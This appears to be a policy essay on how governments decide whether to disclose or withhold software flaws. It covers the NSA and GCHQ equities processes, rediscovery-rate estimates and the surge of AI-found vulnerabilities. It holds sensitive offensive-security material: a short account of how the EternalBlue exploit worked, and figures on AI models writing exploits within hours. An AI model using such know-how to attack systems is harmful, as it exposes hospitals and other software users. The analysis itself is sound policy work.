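The main objection to separation is that it might make the spies' decisions worse. If the defenders leave the NSA, everyone left to decide whether to disclose flaws will work on collection. Suppose this lowers w, the weight given to public losses, from 0.5 to 0.2, and consider a flaw with an intelligence value (V) of 10 and a public loss (L) of 40. The combined agency discloses the flaw because the weighted loss is 20, which exceeds 10. The stand-alone spy agency weights the same loss at only 8, so it withholds the flaw and leaves the country 30 worse off. For intelligence worth 10, the spy agency would accept public losses of up to 50, compared with 20 for the combined agency.

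The new defensive agency could not protest, because it might not know that the flaw existed. It could publish excellent advice on running a mail server, and the hospitals could follow all of it and still be exposed. These numbers are invented and nobody has measured w before and after a split, but the direction seems plausible. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *President Obama's NSA Review Group Is Typical Administration Whitewash* (2013), raised a related doubt, arguing that moving the defenders out might help a little, but that they would still have to fight the bureaucratic weight of a general in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command.

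Supporters of separation can reply that giving defenders a say inside the agency does little if the director has the same incentives as the spies. A defender who loses an argument inside the agency has to drop it or go over the director's head. The chief of a separate agency could take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense, the White House or a congressional committee. That chief would also be blamed for a serious break-in, with no intelligence successes to offset it, and so would have good reason to keep pressing.

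Separation would also change what happens to flaws that the defenders find. Rogers told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the NSA's internal process covered every flaw the agency discovered, so a flaw found by a defender could be used for spying. A separate agency could report the flaw to the software's maker right away. Companies and independent researchers might also tell it about flaws that they would hesitate to show the NSA. With an AI model like the one that found the header flaw in the invented case, it could also find some of the flaws that the spies were keeping secret. Separation would probably lead to more disclosure of the flaws that defenders find and less of the flaws that spies find. Which effect is larger depends on how many dangerous flaws each side finds, and the government does not publish those numbers.

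This still leaves the flaws that only the spy agency knows about. For those, supporters of separation need a rule that makes the spy agency disclose the flaws it finds to someone outside. Biber describes two roles an outside agency can then play. As a "lobbyist", it comments on the other agency's decision, but the other agency may ignore the comments. As a "regulator", it can block the decision, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when another agency's project threatens to wipe out a species. Regulators change more decisions than lobbyists, but they also cause more delay and more disputes for courts or senior officials to settle.

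Besides reorganisation, the President's Review Group recommended that officials from several agencies regularly review the government's use of zero-days, with quick patching as the normal outcome. A government could adopt such a review without splitting the NSA.

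## The case for keeping one agency but binding its choices

When the President's Review Group recommended a regular review of zero-days in December 2013, the United States already had one on paper. Officials had drawn up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) three years earlier, but the government kept its existence secret and most agencies ignored it. An agency has an "equity" in a flaw if it wants to exploit the flaw or see it fixed. In an equities review, agencies with competing equities decide together whether to withhold the flaw or disclose it.

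Supporters of such a review think who decides what happens to the flaws matters more than which agency employs the hackers who find them. In the mail server example, where the intelligence is worth 10 and the public loss is 15, a director who counts public losses at half their value withholds the flaw. A review takes that decision away from the director. Suppose five officials vote on it, counting public losses at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times their value. The last three vote to disclose, because even 0.8 times 15 is 12, which is more than 10. The officials therefore decide by three votes to two to warn the maker, and the NSA's attackers and defenders keep working together.

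Review by other officials fails if the agency doesn't disclose the flaws it finds to them, or if they know too little to challenge what it tells them. Both problems have occurred.

### The first review and Heartbleed

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), a 2010 document that became public through a lawsuit, covers flaws in commercial software, government-built software and industrial control systems. It applies to flaws that the government or its contractors discover and to flaws that companies or foreign allies report to the government. Its stated aim was to make decisions about these flaws quickly and in full consultation with the agencies concerned.

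That consultation didn't happen for three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalled in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013. The agency, which perhaps had the most to lose from disclosing flaws, was deciding for itself whether to disclose them. It followed the policy internally, but its decisions did not reach the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

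The process became public in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software many websites used to encrypt traffic. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and said the government would have disclosed a flaw that serious. To support the denial, it revealed the existence of a formal review, which was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities" unless there was a clear security or law enforcement need.

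Later that month, Daniel published a White House blog post listing nine questions he wanted answered when an agency proposed to withhold a flaw. Four concern the danger: how widely important systems use the product, how much risk the flaw creates if nobody patches it, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with it, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. Two concern the intelligence: how badly the government needs it, and whether it could get it another way. Daniel also asked how likely someone else was to find the flaw, whether it could be patched, and whether the agency could use it briefly and then disclose it.

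The answers for the header flaw in the mail server favor disclosing it. Hospitals run the program, a patch would work, and the NSA would probably not notice a criminal gang reading a town council's mail. But Daniel didn't say how much each answer should count, so the decision can depend on who answers the questions. Two officials could agree on all nine answers and still disagree about whether to disclose the flaw, because one cares more about the foreign ministry's letters and the other about the hospitals.

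### From discovery to decision

The White House released a new charter on 15 November 2017, with a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*. The 2010 policy had emphasised the government's interests, but the new charter gives priority to the public's interest and the security of important systems, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, but not badly configured devices or products built without any security features.

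Suppose the NSA sends the process's secretariat a description of the header flaw and recommends withholding the flaw. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to say whether disclosing or withholding the flaw would affect their own operations. If an agency disagrees with the NSA, specialists from both try to settle the matter, and the NSA can call experts to argue its side. An Equities Review Board then looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result, which sends the dispute to the National Security Council.

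Ten departments and offices sit on the board under the 2017 charter. Four of them mostly speak for people who use flaws: the CIA, the Defense Department (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the Justice Department (including the FBI), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The others are Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. The first four would lose a vote split along these lines, but some of the other six may side with them, since diplomats and the Treasury's sanctions officials read a lot of intelligence and Homeland Security includes the Secret Service, which investigates crimes. Nobody on the board represents software makers, hospitals or the public, an absence that civil liberties groups criticised when the earlier policy came out.

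The charter sorts the criteria into four groups. The first, on defense, resembles Daniel's first questions but adds detail, such as how much access an attacker needs and whether users are likely to install a patch. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. The last two cover the damage to relations with companies and with other countries if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

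Board members have to estimate these things with little information. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws in its own products. It may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built the code into medical devices or cash machines. The loss figure of 15 for the mail server could easily be 5 or 50. If the board relies on the NSA's estimate, the other members vote without adding any independent judgement.

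If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. As a middle course, the board may warn only selected organisations, limit how the government uses the flaw, or let the maker know by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain. If the board decides to withhold, it reviews the flaw every year until it chooses disclosure or the flaw becomes public or gets patched. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, it must notify the secretariat, and the board has one business day to reconsider.

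The main gap in the board's review is that agencies don't have to submit a flaw they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under an understanding that restricts its use. They must still report such flaws to the chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded. As Zero Day explains, a seller will want a non-disclosure agreement if it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to hold, which makes the case for disclosing them stronger than usual. It also gives an agency a reason to buy a flaw on restrictive terms if it expects to lose the board's vote.

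Another exemption favours defence. Officials can take a flaw straight to the maker, without going through the board, if it came from security research or incident response and they intend to disclose it quickly.

The NSA is the secretariat of the American disclosure process. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* calls this the key role, which overstates it. The secretariat circulates submissions, arranges discussions and keeps records. It has no extra vote, and a White House official directs the process. Still, the NSA probably submits many of the flaws, argues for keeping some of them secret, and holds the files that an inspector would need to check whether it had followed the rules. A dishonest secretariat could present its own agency's cases favourably or leave awkward details out of the record. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this,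 but critics cannot rule it out. Giving the files to Homeland Security would remove the suspicion, and the NSA would lose little because it would keep its vote and its experts.

The White House official's role has been less secure than the NSA's. The charter required the secretariat to send an annual report to the president's cybersecurity coordinator, but the Trump administration had abolished that post by the end of 2018.

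### Thirty-nine flaws

For years the government's only public figure was that it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws that went through review. In early 2025, Senator Ron Wyden published the first count, in a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence titled *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten were reconsiderations of flaws the board had decided to withhold in at least one earlier year.

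The document doesn't give the number of flaws reviewed or withheld, so nobody outside can calculate a disclosure rate from it. As a rough guess, if the board disclosed 90 per cent of new submissions in 2023, in line with the government's older figure, it received about 32 and withheld about three. But it also released ten old flaws, more than three years' worth of withheld flaws at that rate. Perhaps the board withheld more in earlier years, or released unusually many old flaws in 2023, or the 90 per cent includes flaws that agencies exploited for years before disclosing them.

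Counting the exempt flaws could change the disclosure rate even more. Suppose the agencies also held 20 flaws bought that year under non-disclosure agreements. The government could still truthfully claim to disclose 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed, but it would have disclosed only 29 of the year's 52 new flaws, or 56 per cent. A classified report does give Congress's intelligence committees the number of exempt flaws.

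The law also requires a public count of how many disclosed flaws makers later patched. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported the number as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect the information. This gap is strange, since the point of disclosure is to get the maker to fix the flaw, and an official could check most cases by reading the maker's security notices. Without that check, the board can't learn from experience whether disclosure tends to protect people or leaves them exposed to attackers who study the announcement.

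The law requires such counts for every year back to 2018, but Zero Day found only the one for 2023, and no later count appears to be public. An aide to Wyden told the publication that figures are also missing for how many decisions were unanimous, how often offensive agencies outvoted defensive ones, and how many outcomes followed an appeal. Those figures would be a much better guide than a total to how much weight the board gives to defence, and they could be published without revealing any individual flaw.

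### The British version

GCHQ published its own equities process in November 2018. In *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. The NCSC's chief executive has a much bigger role than any defender has in Washington.

Three bodies handle decisions about whether to disclose or withhold a flaw, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* from IPCO, the office that oversees the British agencies' use of surveillance powers. A technical panel contains specialists from across the intelligence agencies. An Equity Board adds people from other departments when needed, and its chair, usually from the NCSC, answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also heads an oversight committee, which checks that the process is working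 and can take cases from the board. The members consider who else might find the flaw, which sectors it exposes and how much damage it could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reported that they revisit a decision to withhold within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

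The chief executive, who heads defence, normally has the last word, but in exceptional cases can take the matter to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, the Foreign Secretary. This is probably the most direct way to give defence more weight without splitting an agency. But the chief executive is also one of GCHQ's directors and works for the person who runs the spying. A chief executive who kept overruling colleagues might find them less cooperative, or might not keep the job.

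Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, used the process to defend the dual mandate. Like other opponents of separation, he argued that defenders outside the agency would be much less likely to see the flaws that the spies found or have a say in what happened to them. His argument assumes that the spies would be free to hide those flaws from a separate defender. A law could remove much of his objection by requiring GCHQ to submit every flaw it finds to a board that includes an independent NCSC.

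Levy also called it naive to think governments should disclose everything. Microsoft's chief legal officer, Brad Smith, had proposed almost exactly that in February 2017, when he called for an international convention requiring governments to report flaws to makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. A state that obeyed such a convention would lose a source of intelligence and would have trouble checking whether its rivals obeyed too. The British process allows some withholding to continue but is meant to make it rare.

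It is hard to say how rare this is. Robert Hannigan, a former GCHQ director, told The Cipher Brief that his agency released more than 90 per cent of the flaws it found. The American figure is the same and has the same weaknesses. GCHQ has also reported at least one major flaw to Microsoft. An article in Lawfare pointed out that GCHQ might have disclosed it at once, after using it until an opponent captured it, or after catching someone else using it. Disclosure was sensible in each case, but only the first would suggest a process that leans strongly towards defence.

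The American and British processes each exempt flaws that the other country has shared. If the NSA gives GCHQ the header flaw, no British official can have it disclosed through the British process, and British hospitals depend on a vote in Washington where nobody represents them. A different British exemption favors disclosure. Kevin Townsend, a SecurityWeek journalist, quoted the NCSC's promise that anything reported to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed". A researcher can therefore warn the NCSC about a flaw without giving GCHQ's hackers a chance to argue for keeping it.

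*The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that almost all the decision-makers seem to come from the intelligence community. The Equity Board can include other departments, but the published process doesn't name them. The American board has a broader membership, which always includes Commerce and the Treasury.

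Britain does better on outside inspection. In 2019 IPCO's inspectors made two inspection visits to GCHQ, watched the Equity Board at work and recommended changes. SecurityWeek had been too pessimistic in doubting that IPCO could play any active part, given its legal duty not to jeopardise an intelligence operation. IPCO saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all its decisions over time.

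Individually sensible decisions to withhold flaws can add up to a bad policy because their risks combine. Suppose each withheld flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm in a given year, and the agency holds 40 of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. The agency might still accept that risk if all 40 are valuable. But the risks are not independent when the agency stores its exploits together, because one thief can take them all. One of the exploits stolen from the NSA helped the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017. A panel that considers one flaw at a time could easily count the chance that an outsider finds that flaw and miss the chance that someone steals all of them.

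The inspectors also wanted ministers to see more of the process. They expected GCHQ to begin sending the Foreign Secretary an annual report, and reminded GCHQ that the minister has a legal duty to consider the public's interest in secure communications. At first IPCO did this work only because GCHQ's director had asked it to. Regulations that came into force on 8 December 2022 gave it a legal basis, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. IPCO can still only inspect and recommend, so it can't order GCHQ to disclose a flaw.

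### Whether the review binds anyone

Dave Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, and Matt Tait, a former GCHQ security specialist, wrote in 2016 that the American process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws was "broken". They said it did not meaningfully shape outcomes and provided "thin public relations cover" when people questioned the government's strategy on flaws, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*. Aitel had worked for an agency whose decisions the process is supposed to control, and Tait for its British counterpart, so their criticism can't easily be dismissed as an outsider's misunderstanding.

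Officials replied that the review was real. Neil Jenkins of the Department of Homeland Security told a conference in February 2017 that it was in regular use, with frequent meetings, and that stockpiling flaws was not in the national interest. Rob Knake, a former National Security Council official, said that people had expected the new Trump administration to throw out the process, but that it hadn't. Daniel had said earlier that the government's stockpile was much smaller than people imagined.

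These replies deal with whether officials hold meetings and how many flaws they keep, but Aitel and Tait charged that the meetings don't change much. To refute that, the government would have to show cases in which an agency wanted to keep a valuable flaw and the board made it give the flaw up. The closest public evidence is the ten flaws reconsidered in 2023, which shows that someone reopened old decisions and reversed them. But an agency might have volunteered a flaw because it had found a better one, or because a rival had begun using the same one. Moussouris infers that in earlier reviews the board thought the risk hadn't risen enough to stop using these flaws. The charge of pure window dressing looks too strong, at least for recent years, but the public evidence can't show that the board often overrules the NSA.

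The process also has a weak legal basis, because Congress has written only the reporting duty into statute. The rest is policy, which a president can change so long as the intelligence committees receive notice. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and former CISA strategist, told Zero Day that the process was one of the few places where the White House could "set the dial" between defence and offence. He could imagine the second Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless someone gave a reason to disclose them.

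A statute would make the review rules harder for a president to change. In May 2017, days after WannaCry, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have created a review board by law, chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Congress did not pass it. Six months later the White House published its own charter for the reviews, which gave the public more information but left the president free to rewrite the rules. Opponents of a statute can argue that secret operations need flexible rules, and that Congress may lock in procedures that technology soon makes obsolete. The concern about procedures is reasonable, but Congress could leave the deadlines to the White House and legislate only what makes a review binding, which is that every software flaw is submitted, defenders get a vote, and an inspector outside the agencies sees the result. The main drawback is that the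 government would no longer get some of the flaws that sellers and allies share on condition of secrecy.

### When models find the flaws

The 2017 procedure suits an agency that finds flaws slowly. The public count for 2023 was 39 disclosures. In 2026, companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used its Mythos Preview model to find more than ten thousand flaws in their own software, according to Aspen Digital. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which kinds they find.

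If a similar model gave the NSA 2,000 qualifying flaws a month, the board would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to discuss each month's submissions for ten minutes apiece. It would never catch up, and a flaw waiting in the queue stays open just as if the board had voted to withhold it. The government could avoid this by disclosing each flaw automatically unless an agency asked for a hearing within a few days. The board would then discuss only the few flaws that an agency strongly wanted to keep. It would also need to re-examine its decisions more than once a year if a rival with a new model could repeat the search the next month.

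Faster disclosure wouldn't guarantee faster repair. Aspen Digital thinks discovery is no longer the bottleneck. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, the people who maintain the software have to write a patch, and users have to install it. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program can't handle 200 reports from the NSA in a week. The government would have to report the most serious flaws first, ideally with a suggested fix, and find out which ones the maintainer had fixed. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, a new federal programme for coordinating work on flaws, might help organisations decide what to patch first. But experts told Geller that the government has oversold it (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

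It is also unclear which rules apply when an AI developer and the government find flaws together. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, points out that the June 2026 executive order on testing models' hacking ability sets no process for disclosing what the models find. If NSA staff use a developer's unreleased model to find the header flaw, the government has discovered it and the charter should apply. If the developer found the flaw first and told the NSA in confidence, the agency might treat it as exempt under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer could then warn the mail server's maker, but only if the agreement allowed it.

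The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on reviewing AI security vulnerabilities under the VEP. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Wyden, the senator who has pressed hardest for figures on the VEP, voted against the bill because of other provisions and the handling of classified amendments.

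In July, Healey warned in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that AI might bring back the conditions of the early 2000s, when widespread flaws caused more trouble than stealthy intrusions. His example was SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program that led the investment bank where he worked to disconnect from the internet for a week in January 2003. In September, Healey and Daniel (2026) argued in *After the Flood* that a coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities means the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. They describe the country as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, and recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the makers about some flaws because they thought them so dangerous. Daniel now wants to change a process that he oversaw under Obama and defended against its critics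 in 2016.

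## How much harm withheld flaws do now that AI finds them too

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It sent malformed requests to that service and could then run commands on the machine without the owner clicking anything. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

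On 12 May attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and searched the network for other machines to infect. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A month later another destructive attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit.

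WannaCry, the usual example of the danger of keeping flaws secret, spread through machines whose owners hadn't installed a patch released 59 days earlier. Before that, the NSA had kept the flaw secret for five years, which left every Windows user exposed to anyone who found the flaw or stole the NSA's exploit. Earlier disclosure would have given the hospitals WannaCry hit years to patch instead of two months, and attackers would have had to write their own exploit, though some hospitals would probably still have patched too late.

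The attackers also hadn't found the flaw themselves, so the case offers little evidence about rediscovery. The leak as a whole offers slightly more. Of five serious flaws in it, someone else had already found and used one, and the software's maker had patched it. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) calculate a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent from this, but they warn against relying on it because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock leaked.

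### Two estimates from before AI

The two main studies of rediscovery date from 2017. They cover years when people did nearly all the searching for flaws, sometimes with "fuzzers", programs that feed software junk data until it crashes.

For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, drawn from the records of an anonymous group of exploit developers they called BUSBY. Governments use many of the group's products, and some of its researchers had worked for governments, so its stock of exploits is a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's. Three analysts each spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases, security bulletins and mailing lists for signs that someone else had published it.

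Ablon and Bogart then assumed that an agency removes published flaws from its stock once a year. In the median year, outsiders had published 5.76 per cent of the flaws. The median fell to 0.87 per cent when the agency removed them every 90 days, while the share published over the whole 14 years was about 40 per cent. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after its discovery, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

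The yearly rate and the average life don't fit together well. The average life of 6.9 years comes from a model, fitted to the 127 exploits with usable dates, that assumes a flaw runs the same risk of exposure at every moment. This implies a risk of about 13.5 per cent a year, more than twice the 5.76 per cent usually quoted. The gap is probably partly because the lower number is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, so a few bad years hardly affect it. The median describes a typical year, but an agency that plans to keep a flaw for a long time should care more about the average yearly rate.

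A bigger weakness is that the analysts could count a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of withholding worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and keep it secret too. Ablon and Bogart thought two spy services might find more of the same flaws than a spy service and the public do, because the services look for similar flaws with similar techniques. Two services might also find fewer of the same flaws, because a service that already has a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more.

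Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The American review exempts flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements, and this figure supports the worry that they include some of the flaws least likely to stay secret.

Software makers' records often show when two people have independently reported the same flaw. Herr and colleagues counted these duplicates among 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws had reports from more than one party. The rate was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, 10.8 for Chrome, 14 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android.

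These figures correct a first version that gave a range of 15 to 20 per cent, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* compared with RAND's 6 per cent. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's testing software or repeat reports from one person. They also withdrew a bolder claim, that rediscovery of flaws the American government was withholding might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had applied their rate to another team's estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250 flaws, without knowing whether those flaws resembled the ones in their data.

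Duplicate reports undercount how often different people find the same flaw. Once a patch is out, nobody gains much by reporting the flaw again, so the count for each flaw stops after a few weeks or months. Criminals don't report flaws at all. Even Heartbleed, which two teams found within days of each other, has a single discoverer in OpenSSL's records. The true rate of rediscovery for such software is therefore probably higher than 12.7 per cent. The rate for an intelligence agency's flaws could still be lower, because rewards draw many people to the same popular code, while an agency may hold flaws that take unusual skill to find.

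Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, thought even RAND's estimate of how long they last was too high. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that in his experience the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He had seen many exploits stop working, but a seller also has a reason to say that customers will need frequent replacements.

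### What a yearly rate adds up to

Suppose a flaw has the same chance *r* of rediscovery every year. Its chance of staying secret is 1 − *r* for one year and (1 − *r*)^*t* for *t* years, so the chance that someone rediscovers it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to the average life of 6.9 years that RAND reported.

| Yearly rate | Origin of the rate | Chance of rediscovery within 6.9 years | Time until the chance reaches one half |
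|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 33% | 11.8 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 61% | 5.1 years |
| 20% | Top of their original range | 79% | 3.1 years |
| 50% | Invented, to illustrate faster AI discovery | 99% | 1 year |

At the lowest rate of rediscovery, the NSA could exploit the flaw in the mail server for a four-year presidential term with only a 21 per cent risk that someone else would find it. At a rate of 50 per cent, keeping the flaw for one year would be riskier than keeping it for 6.9 years at the lowest rate, so an agency would have to plan in months.

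Some flaws are easier to find than others, but the formula treats them all alike. Suppose others have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding each flaw in half of an agency's stock, and a 24 per cent chance for each flaw in the other half. Using the average of 12.5 per cent, the formula predicts that others will find 60 per cent of the stock within 6.9 years. Calculating the two halves separately gives only 46 per cent, because others find the easy flaws early and the hard ones remain. More than 60 per cent of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report, which fits this pattern, although it could also just mean that the flaws were soon patched and the count ended.

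An agency could take some comfort from a flaw's age. If people had read the code for five years without noticing the flaw, it was probably hard to find. A new AI model weakens that inference, because a flaw that was hard for people to find may be easy for the model.

### Whether different models find the same flaws

AI discovery of software flaws grew very quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a paper from the policy institute IAPS, reports that an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that for most of 2025 the reported finds numbered in the single digits or tens. In February 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software. Anthropic then gave a newer model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners so they could repair important software before others had similar models. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws,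 all of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

ProPublica obtained a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting about flaws that Mythos had found in SharePoint, which businesses and governments use to manage documents. Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in April alone, and even more in the first half of May. The managers were working towards 31 May, by when they expected the rest of the world to have caught up. An engineer asked whether a release on 1 June would mean that adversaries had Microsoft's bugs on 2 June, and colleagues agreed that it would.

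Those counts don't give a rediscovery rate, because the total number of findable flaws is unknown. If a rival finds 231 flaws at random in SharePoint, the chance that they include any particular secret flaw is 23 per cent if a model could find 1,000 flaws there, but 2.3 per cent if it could find 10,000. A large number of finds may mean that finders are running out of flaws, or that there are far more than anyone thought. Finders also don't search at random, and if different models notice the same kinds of mistake, their finds will overlap more than this calculation suggests.

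*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of whether different AI systems find the same flaws. It had ten small, cheap models search the old code of eight real programs for 95 publicly known flaws that an AI system had already found. Each model searched four times, with and without a short security briefing on the program. A report counted only if it identified the same piece of code, cause, method of attack and consequence. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws. With the briefing, 84 were found by at least one model and 21 by all ten.

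Three of the models, making four passes each, found 70 flaws for only $66. But Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, a median of 911 lines of code, while a real attacker would have to search the whole program. They also used only flaws that an AI system had already found, which leaves out those that AI tends to miss. The researchers work for AISLE, the company whose system first found the flaws.

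Results also varied with the programming language. The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript, which is mostly used for websites, but 31 per cent of those in C, which programmers use for much of the underlying software. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found were in C. So an agency that wants flaws in operating systems and encryption libraries may hold more flaws that cheap models miss.

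Overlap was lower in a smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), in which three models looked for six flaws that public patches linked to Mythos. These models too were told which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and the test dates from May. By July, Healey was writing that models like Mythos and its successor Fable had made such abilities available to everyone.

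A model can also miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next. In HoF-Bench, 62 per cent of successes came from models that found the flaw in some but not all of their four identical passes. Repetition mattered less in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), where 134 of the 158 known flaws that models found turned up in all five runs. That test used small samples of JavaScript, so its flaws were probably easier to find. For harder flaws, each extra run adds another chance of success. If a single run has a 10 per cent chance of finding the header flaw and the runs are independent, 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance of finding it at least once. The yearly rate therefore depends heavily on how many people are searching and how much computing they pay for, so a figure from 2017 can't simply carry over.

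The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, have seen the overlap directly. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for its kernel, or core, said that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). He now saw different people reporting the same bug every day, which he said "never happened before". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Linux's creator complaining of "enormous duplication". According to new guidance from the project, several researchers often find such bugs on the same day.

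Neither man gave a count of the duplicates, so nobody can turn their remarks into a yearly rate. They also describe only flaws that AI can find. But the kernel is written in C and experts had studied it for decades, so it should have been a hard case. A rate of 20 per cent a year now looks too low for flaws that the models on sale can find, though the old estimates may still be about right for flaws they keep missing.

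### When disclosure exposes people too

Faster rediscovery makes withholding less attractive because it increases the harm to the public that an agency should weigh against the intelligence, and shortens the time in which the agency can collect any. The agency may also lose less by disclosing a flaw than it used to. IAPS expects that states with enough computing power could search a target's particular software when they need a way in, instead of keeping a stock of flaws. If the NSA can replace the header flaw within a week, it loses little by reporting it.

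The abundance of flaws also supports the argument that withholding one does little harm. Ablon and Bogart noted that if another usable flaw nearly always exists, fixing one gives the public only modest protection. By that reasoning, a SharePoint user with hundreds of unpatched flaws is hardly safer when the NSA reports one more. This is true for a while, but it becomes less true as Microsoft fixes them. On 14 July the company released patches for more than 600 flaws across its products, after a record of more than 200 the month before. Once a maker has fixed the flaws that AI models can find, one that the NSA has withheld could be among the few left.

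The stronger argument against disclosure is that attackers now exploit a published flaw long before most owners patch it. IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Its figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws. Healey says the time was ten months five years ago and is three hours now.

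These averages probably overstate the change. They leave out flaws that nobody exploits, and recent flaws have had little time to be exploited late. If attackers first use an April 2026 flaw in 2028, it will raise the average only then. Still, writing an exploit has plainly become much faster. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Healey cites a test in which Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from already public flaws within a few hours, for well under $20,000.

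Owners are far slower. Organisations take 243 days on average to patch a flaw, according to Healey. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15 per cent installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half said they lacked staff or expertise, and about as many feared having to stop work.

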